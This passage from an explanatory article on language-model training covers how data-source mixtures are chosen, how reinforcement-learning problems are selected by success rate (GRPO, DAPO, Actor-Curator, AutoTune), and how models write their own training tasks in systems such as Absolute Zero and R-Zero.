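|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| Data Mixing Laws (regression) | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Skill-It | one per source | 5 of 6 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 of 6 | −0.4 | +6.9 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 of 6 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 of 6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

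None of the existing methods improved results every time, and the declines were often larger than the improvements. DoReMi did worst when mixing web pages, code and Wikipedia.

To explain why, Chen and colleagues showed that four of these methods rest on similar assumptions. Each assumes that a source's loss, or the logarithm of that loss's distance from a floor, changes linearly with the sources' shares of the mixture. This assumption fit real training runs well, but the problem was the values the methods used for its parameters. DoReMi's update, for example, implicitly assumes that training on a source lowers the loss on that source only, so it doesn't account for how training on web pages helps with Wikipedia.

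The paper's method, Aioli, measures these effects during the main run. In each round, the model trains briefly on several mixtures, each dominated by a different source, and the algorithm records how the loss on every source changes. It then increases the shares of the sources that lowered the total loss most. Aioli beat equal shares on all six combinations, though only by 0.27 on average.

The test somewhat disadvantages DoReMi, which aims to improve results on the worst-off source rather than the average. Xie and colleagues also found DoReMi more useful with 22 sources than with eight, and most of Aioli's combinations had two or three. The models were also small. But equal shares take no computation to choose, and the 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues still lists them, along with shares proportional to size, as strong baselines. In *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025)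 write that developers still explore mixtures by rule of thumb because no learned method has proved reliable. They propose using the results of earlier proxy runs to choose the next one, including the size of its model, and report finding the best mixture over 500% faster than RegMix in their largest experiments. Olmix is an exception to the reliance on rules of thumb, since developers used it for Olmo 3.

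### Why small trials mislead when data repeats

All of these methods that use proxies assume that a good mixture for a short run is also good for a long one. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, identified a common situation in which this fails. The number of passes through a source is

passes = (tokens in the run × share of the source) / size of the source.

A longer run with the same shares therefore repeats a small source more often, and each further pass teaches the model less.

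One experiment mixed WikiText, a 117-million-token set of good Wikipedia articles, with a much larger web crawl. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, or almost five passes through it. In a trial one-sixteenth as long, a 15% share covers less than a third of WikiText. Repetition does almost no harm in such a short run, and the best mixture in the trial was WikiText alone. A developer who used that mixture for the full run would have gone through WikiText 32 times.

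The remedy is to shrink the data in proportion to the run. If the trial is one-sixteenth as long as the full run, the developer keeps one-sixteenth of WikiText for it, so a given share of the mixture means the same number of passes over WikiText in both runs. With this change, the error in the share of web text chosen using the trial fell from 0.85 to 0.10. When biomedical abstracts replaced WikiText, the error fell from 0.70 to 0.15.

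The fix made the prediction worse at 30 million parameters, because a model that small needed about 24 passes through WikiText and the shrunken dataset held too little distinct text to learn from. Developers can also get good predictions without the fix by running several trials of increasing length and extending the trend. For the largest model, this became more accurate than the matched trial only after the trials had used between 44% and 94% of the full run's tokens. With three sources, a single matched trial was not enough, though two identified the best mixture for a 757-million-parameter model.

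Zhou and colleagues ran each configuration once in their main experiments and judged mixtures only by the loss on the scarce, high-quality sources. A developer who also cared about ordinary web text would presumably want more of it in the mixture. Their runs were also tiny by current standards, but the underlying arithmetic applies at any size. They know of no published method for predicting mixtures that takes the number of passes as an input. Olmix's cap prevents the final run from repeating a source too often, but the predictor doesn't account for how useful the permitted repeats are.

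In RegMix, by contrast, tiny models ranked mixtures almost perfectly for runs 25 times as long. A likely reason for the difference is that RegMix drew its random mixtures around the natural proportions of the data, which keeps small sources from taking large shares and being repeated many times.

### Does the order matter?

A mixture sets how much of each source a model trains on, but not the order of the examples. By default, developers shuffle everything. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2009 that starting with easy examples helps. In 2021, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur tested this in *When Do Curricula Work?* by training image classifiers in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orders, with the pool of training images growing at the same pace in each. Under standard conditions the three did about equally well, so any benefit came from the growing pool, not the order. Easy-to-hard training did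 help when training time was short or the labels were noisy.

Those exceptions could matter for language models, because much of their training text is noisy and they train on most of it only once or a few times. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025), Luo and colleagues tested one version of the idea by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on text sorted from lowest to highest quality. With a constant learning rate, sorting clearly beat shuffling. With the usual schedule, in which the learning rate falls towards zero, most of the advantage disappeared, because the best text came when each batch could change the model least. A gentler decline, combined with averaging the last few saved versions of the model, restored a gain of about 1.6% on standard benchmarks. The learning rate schedule may therefore partly explain why earlier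 studies found no benefit from ordering.

Changing the mixture during training also sets the order of the data, but by source instead of by single example. Some methods follow a fixed schedule. Developers of multilingual models often replace each language's natural share p<sub>i</sub> with p<sub>i</sub><sup>1/T</sup> and rescale the results to add up to 1, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues. A higher "temperature" T makes the shares more even. The training schedule for one model, mmBERT, raises T from 1.43 to 2.00 and then to 3.33. With two languages at 90% and 10%, the smaller one would get 18%, then 25%, then 34%.

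Aioli changes the mixture during training in response to the model. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used other methods to find a mixture in short trials, then compared keeping it fixed for the full run with letting Aioli adjust it. Adjustment improved perplexity in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 on average. This is good evidence for correcting a poor mixture midway, but weak evidence about order, because the adjusted runs also used different total amounts of text from each source. A cleaner test would compare an adjusted run with one trained on exactly the same text in shuffled order.

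For pretraining, the case for a particular data order is weaker than the case for a particular mixture. DoReMi adjusts each data source's share throughout the proxy model's training, but it trains the large model only on the average of those shares, so the order is lost.

### What people still decide

People still choose the sources and decide where one ends and the next begins. If the whole web counts as a single source, an algorithm can't favour science pages over celebrity gossip. Xie and colleagues grouped text by where it came from and suspected that finer groups would work better. The Olmix team split one web dataset into 24 topics and a code collection into 15 programming languages.

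People also choose the target that the algorithm optimizes. In *Olmix*, the target is the average over 52 tests of mathematics, code and common-sense questions. Each subtest counts as a separate test, so a benchmark with many parts influences the mixture more than one with few. If no test covers poetry, poetry gets a share only if it improves results on the tested subjects, or because a penalty keeps the mixture near the data's natural proportions. DoReMi needs no tests, but it optimizes for performance on every listed source, so choosing the sources also sets the target.

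Finally, people set the limit on how many times data can be repeated. The Olmix team used four passes in their main experiments, following earlier research that found little harm up to that point, although Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the right limit depends on the size of the model. When the Olmix team loosened the limit from two passes towards no limit, the share of web pages about software development rose steadily and the share about literature fell. Under a tight limit, literature had mostly been filling the space left once the scarcer, more useful pages had been repeated as often as allowed.

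## How does a model's success rate decide which problems it trains on?

A model learns nothing from a problem when all its rollouts get the same reward, so its success rate helps identify which problems are worth trying again. Some selection rules discard the useless problems after the model has tried them. Others predict which problems will be useful, or measure how much the model improved after training on each one.

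### Why problems of middling difficulty teach most

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the name of the group-average scoring method described earlier. To see how much the rewards in a group vary, suppose a rollout earns a reward r of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then p. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average of r² is also p, so the variance of the reward is

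Var(r) = E[r²] − E[r]² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

This is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

The same expression determines how much a small improvement raises the success rate. If a training step raises the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a small amount δ, the success rate rises by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, the model gains about 2.5 percentage points on a problem it solves half the time, but only about 0.1 points on one it solves 99% of the time.

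A group of G rollouts is wasted if all are right, which has probability p<sup>G</sup>, or all are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. The expected share of wasted groups is therefore

p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>.

| Success rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Wasted groups of 8 | Wasted groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.21 | 5.8% | 0.3% |
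| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92% | 85% |

Larger groups waste less but cost more, and they hardly help at the extremes.

GRPO divides scores by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the preference for middling problems. Gu, Light and colleagues (2026) show in *ACTOR-CURATOR* that the average size of a rollout's score is then 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. At p = 0.9 this is 60% of its maximum, while the variance is only 36% of its maximum. If one rollout in eight is correct, it scores +2.6 and each wrong one scores −0.4. A hard problem seldom produces a group with any correct answers, but when it does, training strongly reinforces them.

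The derivation shows how strongly a problem can change the model, but not how useful the change is. A model that guesses blindly on yes-or-no questions has a success rate of 0.5, so these questions have the highest possible variance even if rewarding a correct guess doesn't reinforce sound reasoning. The variance, p(1 − p), also doesn't measure whether practice on one problem helps with others.

### Dynamic sampling

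The best-known rule built on this idea comes from *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The team noticed that the share of problems their model always solved grew during training, so fewer problems in each batch affected the model and the updates became noisier.

Their solution, dynamic sampling, replaces the wasted groups:

1. Draw a batch of problems and make 16 rollouts on each.
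2. Discard every problem whose rollouts are all right or all wrong.
3. Draw more problems until 512 useful ones remain, then update the model.

If 40% of groups are wasted, filling a batch takes about 853 problems and 13,700 rollouts, compared with 8,192 rollouts without the rule. Zero-variance filtering is an alternative that takes less compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) describes it as leaving a problem out of the loss when all its rollouts get the same reward, and reports that training on hard problems could still become unstable with this filter when the model hit on a rare correct answer.

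Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics questions. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Four other changes to the method, added one after another, brought the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest gain of the five. Because the team added dynamic sampling last, it might have added more or less without the other changes. They averaged each score over 32 attempts at the test, which reduces the noise from testing but not the variation between training runs.

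The extra rollouts had little effect on total training time because, in the team's set-up, each round has to wait for the longest answers anyway, and the model needed fewer updates. Other teams have found that the method adds more training time. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) describes training a model to judge image quality. About 16% of GRPO's groups were wasted, but dynamic sampling required 87% more rollouts and lengthened each pass through the data from 0.81 to 1.13 hours. The model's average correlation with the reference ratings rose by less than 0.01, and the team went back to GRPO.

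*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the cost of a stricter rule, which keeps trying the same problem until it has one success and one failure. The expected number of rollouts is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 1,

or 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01. The paper attributes this rule to DAPO, but Yu and colleagues' algorithm drops an unhelpful problem and draws another, so the formula overstates what DAPO spends on any one problem.

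Dropping problems also means the model rarely learns from those that are hard but solvable. With p = 0.01, for example, eight rollouts include a correct answer only 8% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling therefore confines training to a narrow band of problems of middling difficulty and may keep the model from improving at the limits of its ability. It instead varies the number of rollouts, with more for difficult problems. For the same problem, 64 rollouts raise the chance of at least one correct answer to 47%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the score of the rare correct answers to hard problems.

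Very hard problems may not be worth this effort. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted problems by whether the starting model could solve them within a limited number of attempts. Models trained on only the easy and medium problems did better than models trained on all of them, and the problems the starting model kept failing helped least. The two positions are compatible if the hard problems worth the effort are those the model can occasionally solve.

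### Predicting which problems will be useful

Dynamic sampling identifies useless problems only after the model has generated rollouts for them. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods that predict difficulty in advance.

The simplest prediction is that the model will keep solving problems it has mastered. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a training recipe called ScaleRL, which records success rates and permanently removes a problem once the model succeeds in at least 90% of its attempts at it. This takes almost no extra compute. However, if the model later loses the skill, the recipe can't use the removed problem to detect the loss or help restore the skill.

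Other rules keep revising their predictions. According to *ThinkPrior* (2026), a method called GRESO uses past rewards to predict which problems will again give identical results, but still tries these problems occasionally in case the model has changed. Another method, GPS, uses what it learns about one problem to make predictions about others. Methods that rely on past attempts have little information at the start of training. ThinkPrior therefore starts with difficulty estimates from outside sources and updates them with the model's own results.

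Researchers often treat problem selection as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of many slot machines to play without knowing what each pays. The gambler has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying others. Selecting training problems is harder because the payouts change as the model learns, partly because of which problems were selected.

In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) track each problem's estimated usefulness, measured by the variance of its rewards, and how uncertain that estimate is. Their simplest method draws a random value from the plausible range for each problem's usefulness and picks the problems with the highest draws. It therefore favours problems that look useful but sometimes tries ones whose usefulness is uncertain.

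After each trial, the method updates the estimate. If the estimate is μ, its uncertainty σ and the new measurement y, the surprise is s = (y − μ)/σ. The method multiplies the weight λ of the old evidence by e<sup>−s²</sup> and then averages:

new μ = (λe<sup>−s²</sup>μ + y) / (λe<sup>−s²</sup> + 1).

Suppose a problem has an estimated usefulness of 0.9, with an uncertainty of 0.2 and a weight of 4, and the new measurement is 0.5. An ordinary weighted average would lower the estimate to 0.82. With this method, the surprise is −2, so the weight of the old evidence falls to 0.07 and the estimate drops to 0.53. This lets the method react quickly when the model suddenly masters a type of problem.

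The full method, Bayesian Manifold Curriculum, also groups problems into a tree by how similar the model's internal representations of them are. The results on one geometry problem then affect the chance of choosing related ones. The method also uses the tree to spread each batch over several types of problem, which a rule based on difficulty alone isn't designed to do.

### From learning progress to Actor-Curator

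Success rates show where a model might learn, but they don't show whether it did. Learning-progress methods measure the improvement directly. The progress on task m from training step i to the next is

LP(m) = P(m; π<sub>i+1</sub>) − P(m; π<sub>i</sub>),

where π<sub>i</sub> is the model at step i and P is its performance on the task. The method then chooses tasks with high recent progress. Graves and colleagues' 2017 algorithm worked in this way and treated the choice of task as a bandit problem. Prioritised level replay, a 2021 method for agents that learn from randomly generated game levels, uses a related signal. It returns most often to the levels where the agent's predictions of its own reward were most wrong, and adds some weight for levels it has not visited recently.

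Progress on a single mathematics problem is hard to measure. If a model's true success rate is 0.5, the rate measured from eight rollouts has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. The difference between two such measurements has a standard deviation of 25 points, far more than one training step is likely to improve the rate. Learning-progress methods are therefore easier to apply to a few broad tasks than to thousands of separate problems.

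Actor-Curator avoids measuring the success rate twice. The actor is the model in training, and the curator is a second network that chooses its problems. Gu and colleagues set the curator the objective

max Σ<sub>t</sub> [J(π<sub>t+1</sub>) − J(π<sub>t</sub>)],

where J is the actor's average reward over a fixed distribution of problems. The sum is just the actor's total improvement from start to finish. To divide the credit among problems, the method assigns problem x the value

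u(x) = w(x) · E[(π<sub>t+1</sub>(y|x) / π<sub>t</sub>(y|x)) · A(y|x)],

where w(x) is the problem's share of that distribution, y is a rollout by the old actor, and A is its reward minus the average. The fraction compares how probable the rollout is after the update with how probable it was before. The updated actor only needs to process the old rollouts once, without writing new ones.

Take the problem about the baker's bags of rolls. Two of eight rollouts are correct, so A is 0.75 for each correct one and −0.25 for each wrong one. Suppose the update makes the correct rollouts 1.3 times as probable and the wrong ones 0.9 times as probable. The average is

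(2 × 1.3 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.9 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.075,

which matches a rise in the success rate from 25% to 32.5%. Had the update left these probabilities unchanged, the value would have been zero, even though the variance of the rewards was the same.

The curator gets results only for the problems it selects, so it divides each problem's value by the chance of selecting that problem. In the basic version of the algorithm, it then multiplies the selection probability by e<sup>ηu</sup>, where u is the divided value and η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. DoReMi uses the same kind of update to change the shares of data sources. Learning a separate probability for each of 30,000 problems would be slow, so the curator is a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that reads a problem and scores it. It can therefore score problems that the actor has never tried.

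Gu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter actor and compared Actor-Curator with uniform sampling, in which every problem is equally likely to be chosen. They also tested SEC, which chooses among hand-made groups of problems, and PCL, which predicts success rates and favours problems with a predicted rate near 50%. The table shows the highest score each method reached in its first 100 training steps.

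| Test | Uniform | SEC | PCL | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

Actor-Curator did best on four tests, but uniform sampling did best on MATH500. The gains on Countdown and ARC-1D are more convincing than the 29% relative gain on AIME, which amounts to nine correct answers out of 30 instead of seven. PCL, which follows the variance argument most closely, beat uniform sampling only on Countdown. The curator also did worse when the researchers replaced its improvement measure with the average size of the scores. Both results suggest that a success rate near 50% is an imperfect guide to how much a model will learn.

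The curator increased training time by about 9%, but Gu and colleagues report reaching comparable scores up to 80% faster. The curator chose easier problems at first and gradually moved to harder ones without being instructed to. Gu and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the algorithm gets closer, on average, to the best possible choices as training continues, provided the usefulness of problems does not change too quickly. The version they tested only approximates that algorithm.

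### Asking a language model to forecast the effect

Actor-Curator credits each problem only with the improvement on that problem. Practice on an easy problem may be worth more than this, because it can make a harder one learnable. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, set out conditions under which it is best to choose the task with the most expected progress. All tasks must matter equally, and training on one must not immediately affect the others or change how well the agent learns later. Real training rarely meets the last two conditions. Past progress also can't be used to choose among tasks the agent has never succeeded at.

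To fill these gaps, the researchers asked a language model to forecast how tasks would affect one another. The learner was a separate agent in Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The researchers defined 256 goals. Before training began, the language model read descriptions of the goals and the learner and estimated which goals would help with which others. It also named goals the agent would probably need to achieve before it could make progress on a particular target.

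Leaving out some rescaling, the main priority of a goal m is

h(LP(m)) × [w(m) + αD(m)],

where h converts recent progress into a priority, w is the importance of the goal itself, D is its forecast benefit to other goals, and α sets how much the forecast counts. Suppose the only goal that matters is to collect 64 pieces of wood. The language model might give a strength of 0.9 to the link from 16 pieces to 32, and 0.8 to the link from 32 to 64. If each link also carries a discount of 0.9, the 16-piece goal gets a D of 0.9² × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58. Progress on it is then valuable even while the agent still fails at 64.

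When agents trained for one target at a time, the forecasts made a large difference on three of the four targets. After about 1.5 billion game steps, agents trained with forecasts reached the dungeon in 44% of attempts, collected 64 pieces of wood in 17% and placed a furnace in 79%. The figures for agents that used learning progress alone were 2%, 0% and 0%. That method was at a disadvantage here because it gave all the other goals the same priority as the target, although only the target mattered. On the fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the forecasts sped up learning but did not clearly change the final result. Agents that practised only the target never succeeded at any of the four. When the researchers shuffled the goals in the main forecast, some of the benefit remained, partly because the shuffled version happened to favour useful preparatory goals.

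When all 256 goals mattered equally, learning progress beat both uniform sampling and a rule that favoured goals of middling difficulty. For an ordinary agent, the forecasts then brought modest early gains that disappeared by the end of training. For an agent that could reuse behaviour learned for one goal while pursuing another, the forecasts raised the final average success rate from 25.5% to 31.3%. The language model made its forecasts only once and predicted only helpful effects, so it could not correct a mistaken forecast or identify when practice on one goal would harm another.

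### How much can selection save in theory?

The experiments depend on particular models and problems, but Rajaraman and colleagues ask how much an autocurriculum can save in general. In their first setting, a teacher can write a perfect worked solution to any problem, and a verifier can easily check final answers. The aim is to train a model with an error rate of at most ε. The number d measures the complexity of the class of models being considered, which is roughly how many different behaviours the class can produce.

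A standard fine-tuning method asks for a solution to every training problem and needs on the order of d/ε of them. The new algorithm, AutoTune, needs on the order of d. It trains a series of models, or an ensemble, whose answers it combines by a vote:

1. Split the training problems into batches, one for each round.
2. Use the verifier to count how many of the models trained so far answer each problem in the next batch correctly.
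3. Select problems at random, with more weight on those where the next model's vote could make the most difference.
4. Ask the teacher for worked solutions to the selected problems only.
5. Train a new model on the solutions until it is right on at least three quarters of such problems, and add it to the ensemble.

The weights in step 3 assume that each later model will be right with probability 3/4. They shift AutoTune's focus during training from problems that earlier models got wrong to problems where the vote is close. In an ensemble of five, for example, a problem's weight before the third model trains is 9/16 if both earlier models got it wrong, 6/16 if one got it right, and 1/16 if both did. Before the fifth model trains, only problems with exactly two correct votes out of four have any weight, because the last vote cannot change the majority on the others.

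Each round requires roughly d worked solutions, and the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), so the total number of solutions rises slowly as the target error ε falls. The number of problems needed rises much faster, because an ensemble that errs on one problem in a thousand has to try about a thousand problems to find each error. AutoTune therefore reduces the teacher's work but still needs on the order of d/ε problems to check.

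The reinforcement learning result replaces the teacher with a starting model that produces the correct chain of reasoning for each problem with probability at least 1/C, so finding one correct solution takes about C rollouts. Without selection, the method searches for a solution to every problem, which takes about dC/ε rollouts in total. Selection limits the search to the problems that the current ensemble needs, and the method only checks the rest.

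| Resource | Without selection | With autocurriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions from a teacher | d/ε | d |
| Problems for fine-tuning | d/ε | d/ε |
| Rollouts in reinforcement learning | dC/ε | dC + d/ε |

These expressions leave out constants and logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000, C = 100 and a target error of 1%, the number of rollouts falls from 10 million to 200,000. Real language models have a far larger d, so the example illustrates the ratio rather than a realistic number of rollouts.

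Rajaraman and colleagues describe DAPO as a heuristic version of the same principle. Both DAPO and AutoTune avoid putting effort into problems the model has already solved. But DAPO discards a problem when every rollout is wrong, while AutoTune can get help from the teacher or, in reinforcement learning, keep searching until it finds a correct solution. The proof therefore does not directly explain DAPO's results.

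### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a perfect verifier, and verifier errors would do more harm under an autocurriculum than under uniform sampling. Suppose 1% of the stored answers are wrong and the model solves 99% of all problems correctly. About half of the answers the verifier rejects will be correct. A method that seeks out failures would therefore spend about half its training effort on the faulty problems, although they make up only 1% of the collection. Dynamic sampling is less vulnerable to wrong stored answers. If the model reliably gives the right answer and the verifier always rejects it, every answer in the group is marked wrong and the rule discards the group.

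The second assumption is that the teacher is a model in the class that solves every problem. If even the best available model would fail on 2% of problems, the ensemble is not guaranteed to get below that rate, and it might keep selecting problems that none of its members can learn. The assumption about the starting model is also strong. When that model has almost no chance of solving a problem, the method drops the problem. Rajaraman and colleagues address this limit in a follow-up paper on learners that break problems into smaller ones.

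The algorithm outputs a vote among many models rather than a single improved model. With the values in the basic algorithm, the vote uses 16K × ln(1/ε) models, where ε is the error rate and K is a constant the researchers describe only as large. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 74 times K. A developer might train one model to imitate the vote, but the guarantee would not apply to that model.

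The guarantee also covers final answers only. If the full reasoning had to match the teacher's, the number of worked solutions needed would rise back to d/ε, because the verifier cannot check the intermediate steps. The strongest version applies to models that always give the same answer to the same problem. For models whose answers to the same problem vary randomly, as language models' usually do, the basic guarantee is at least 60% accuracy on nearly every problem. If each problem has only one correct answer, taking the most common of many answers restores high accuracy.

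The paper contains no experiments. It proves that selection can bring large savings under favourable conditions, but not that present training systems achieve them.

### Faster training or a better model?

A selection rule can speed up training without improving the final model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* separates these effects by fitting a curve to each training run, with one number for the level of performance the run approaches and another for how efficiently it gets there. The paper uses three runs of the same recipe to estimate how much these numbers vary by chance, and is more careful than most comparisons of selection rules.

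A method's measured speed also depends on the unit used. Yu and colleagues report that their full method beat an earlier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with half as many training steps. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that, with dynamic sampling, step counts usually include only the steps that update the model. The number of sampling rounds can be several times larger. A developer who pays for computation needs to compare hours or rollouts.

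McKenzie and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems and changing only the selection rule. The adaptive methods produced about 40% more useful groups than uniform sampling, and the models improved faster on the training problems. Dynamic sampling made every group useful but took much longer. The methods that predicted usefulness kept much of dynamic sampling's advantage per step while taking little more time than uniform sampling, especially for the larger model.

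These advantages did not carry over consistently to new problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model, no method did best on every test. Uniform sampling was strong on AIME 2025, while Bayesian Manifold Curriculum did well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Dynamic sampling had the strongest learning signal but did poorly on Chinese mathematics and science. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this partly to the standard software, which fills each batch on a first-come, first-served basis and skips the surplus, so rare types of problem can be underrepresented. Models with similar scores on the training set may also have learned to solve different problems, which affects whether anyone can repeat such a run.

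Other comparisons have found little or no benefit. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling improved the quantity that training optimises but not the model's accuracy on the task. However, the rule it describes can remove the correct answers from a group and keep the wrong ones. DAPO removes whole groups, so the experiment may have tested a different method from DAPO's. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found that difficulty-based curricula had no consistent advantage over random sampling on synthetic reasoning tasks, across several model families and in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is good evidence against sorting problems from easy to hard, but weaker evidence against skipping problems that currently give no signal.

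There is some evidence that choosing problems by success rate also produces a better final model. Examples are DAPO's rise from 42% to 50% and, in a very different setting, the Craftax agents' lasting gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether training makes new problems solvable or only makes a correct first attempt more likely, by counting the problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. A curriculum aimed at the edge of the model's ability improved this count more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning. Over successive rounds, the model also began to occasionally solve some training problems that had been out of reach, so it could start to learn from them.

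## How do models write their own training tasks?

If every problem in the bank is too easy or too hard for the model, a selection rule won't help. A model that writes its own problems could produce ones of the difficulty it needs.

Most of these systems have a proposer that writes problems and a solver that tries to answer them, and often a single network plays both roles. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems that suit the solver's current ability, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves. Researchers call this asymmetric self-play. In ordinary self-play, which produced the Go and chess program AlphaZero, both sides play the same game.

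The idea of a model writing its own training tasks is older than large language models. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 2000s, in which one agent invented questions for another to answer. POET, a 2019 system for simulated walkers, made random changes to its obstacle courses and kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Its courses could contain only a few kinds of obstacle, such as gaps and stumps, whereas a language model can write a problem about almost anything, which makes its problems much harder to check.

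### One round of Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero gets around the checking problem by using computer programs as problems. Each problem starts from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. For the baker's rolls, the program might subtract the rolls sold from the rolls made and divide the rest by the size of a bag. With the input (24, 9, 5), its output is 3. Hiding one of the three parts turns them into a question:

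- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. Any input that gives 3 is correct, so (15, 0, 5) is as good as (24, 9, 5).
- **Induction:** the solver sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. Its program must also work on pairs it has not seen, so it can't simply list the answers it was shown.

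For a deduction question, one round goes like this:

1. **Propose.** The model sees a few programs it wrote earlier and an instruction to write something different. It writes a new program and an input.
2. **Check.** Python runs the program. The system rejects the program if it crashes or returns nothing, if it uses certain packages that could damage the computer, or if a second run gives a different output. Otherwise the output becomes the stored answer.
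3. **Solve.** The same model, now acting as the solver, tries the question several times.
4. **Score.** A correct attempt earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. A valid proposal earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeded.
5. **Update.** A training step reinforces the high-scoring proposals and answers.

Suppose the solver gets two of eight attempts right. The success rate is 0.25, so the proposal's reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The update compares this with the rewards of other deduction proposals. If their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.25, the proposal scores (0.75 − 0.5)/0.25 = +1, and the model becomes more likely to write programs like it. The system keeps a separate average for each combination of role and question type, six in all.

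*Survive or Collapse* (2026), which describes this kind of loop formally, uses the term "data gate" for the test a task must pass before the model trains on it. In Absolute Zero, the data gate is step 2. Python also supplies the answer, which makes the system tolerant of the proposer's mistakes. If the model meant to subtract the rolls sold but added them instead, the program outputs 6, and 6 is still the right answer because the task asks what the program outputs. If the model made the same mistake when writing the answer to a word problem, the solver would learn something false.

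Zhao and colleagues started the loop with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though they say it could have started without any. The untrained model then wrote a stock of valid examples. Every valid program the model writes joins the stock, whatever reward it earned. When the model writes too few valid new programs to fill a batch, older ones from the stock fill the rest.

### Three formulas for the right difficulty

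Most mathematics problems do not come with a program that computes the answer. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) and *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treat the solver's most common answer as correct. In their mathematics experiments, p is the share of attempts that match this answer, which may be wrong, rather than a true success rate as in Absolute Zero.

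All three systems reward the proposer according to p, but they favour different problems. The table shows the reward for a problem that the solver tries eight times. SQLM stands for Self-Questioning Language Models.

| System | Proposer's reward | p = 0.125 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLM | 1, or 0 if the answers all agree or all differ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
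| R-Zero | 1 − 2\|p − ½\|, before a penalty for repetition | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The value of 0 for SQLM follows the description of its experiments, in which Chen and colleagues count a problem as too hard if all eight attempts give different answers, so that only one matches the most common answer. Their printed equation would give 1 instead, because under it a problem is too hard only when no attempt matches the most common answer, which can never happen.

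SQLM's reward removes only the extremes. R-Zero's is highest at one half, in line with the argument that rewards vary most there. Absolute Zero's favours hard problems, but with a sharp drop: a problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one never solved earns nothing. Since luck affects which of these happens, it helps to work out the average reward for a problem with a true success rate of p. Over n attempts, the average of 1 minus the measured rate is 1 − p. The rule takes away a reward of 1 whenever every attempt fails, which happens with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. So

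expected reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

With eight attempts per problem, the proposer's expected reward peaks at 0.65, when the solver's chance of success on each attempt is p ≈ 0.26. At p = 0.125 the expected reward is only 0.53, because all eight attempts fail about a third of the time. With 16 attempts, the peak moves to p ≈ 0.17. The number of attempts therefore affects how hard the proposer's problems should become, as well as how much compute is used.

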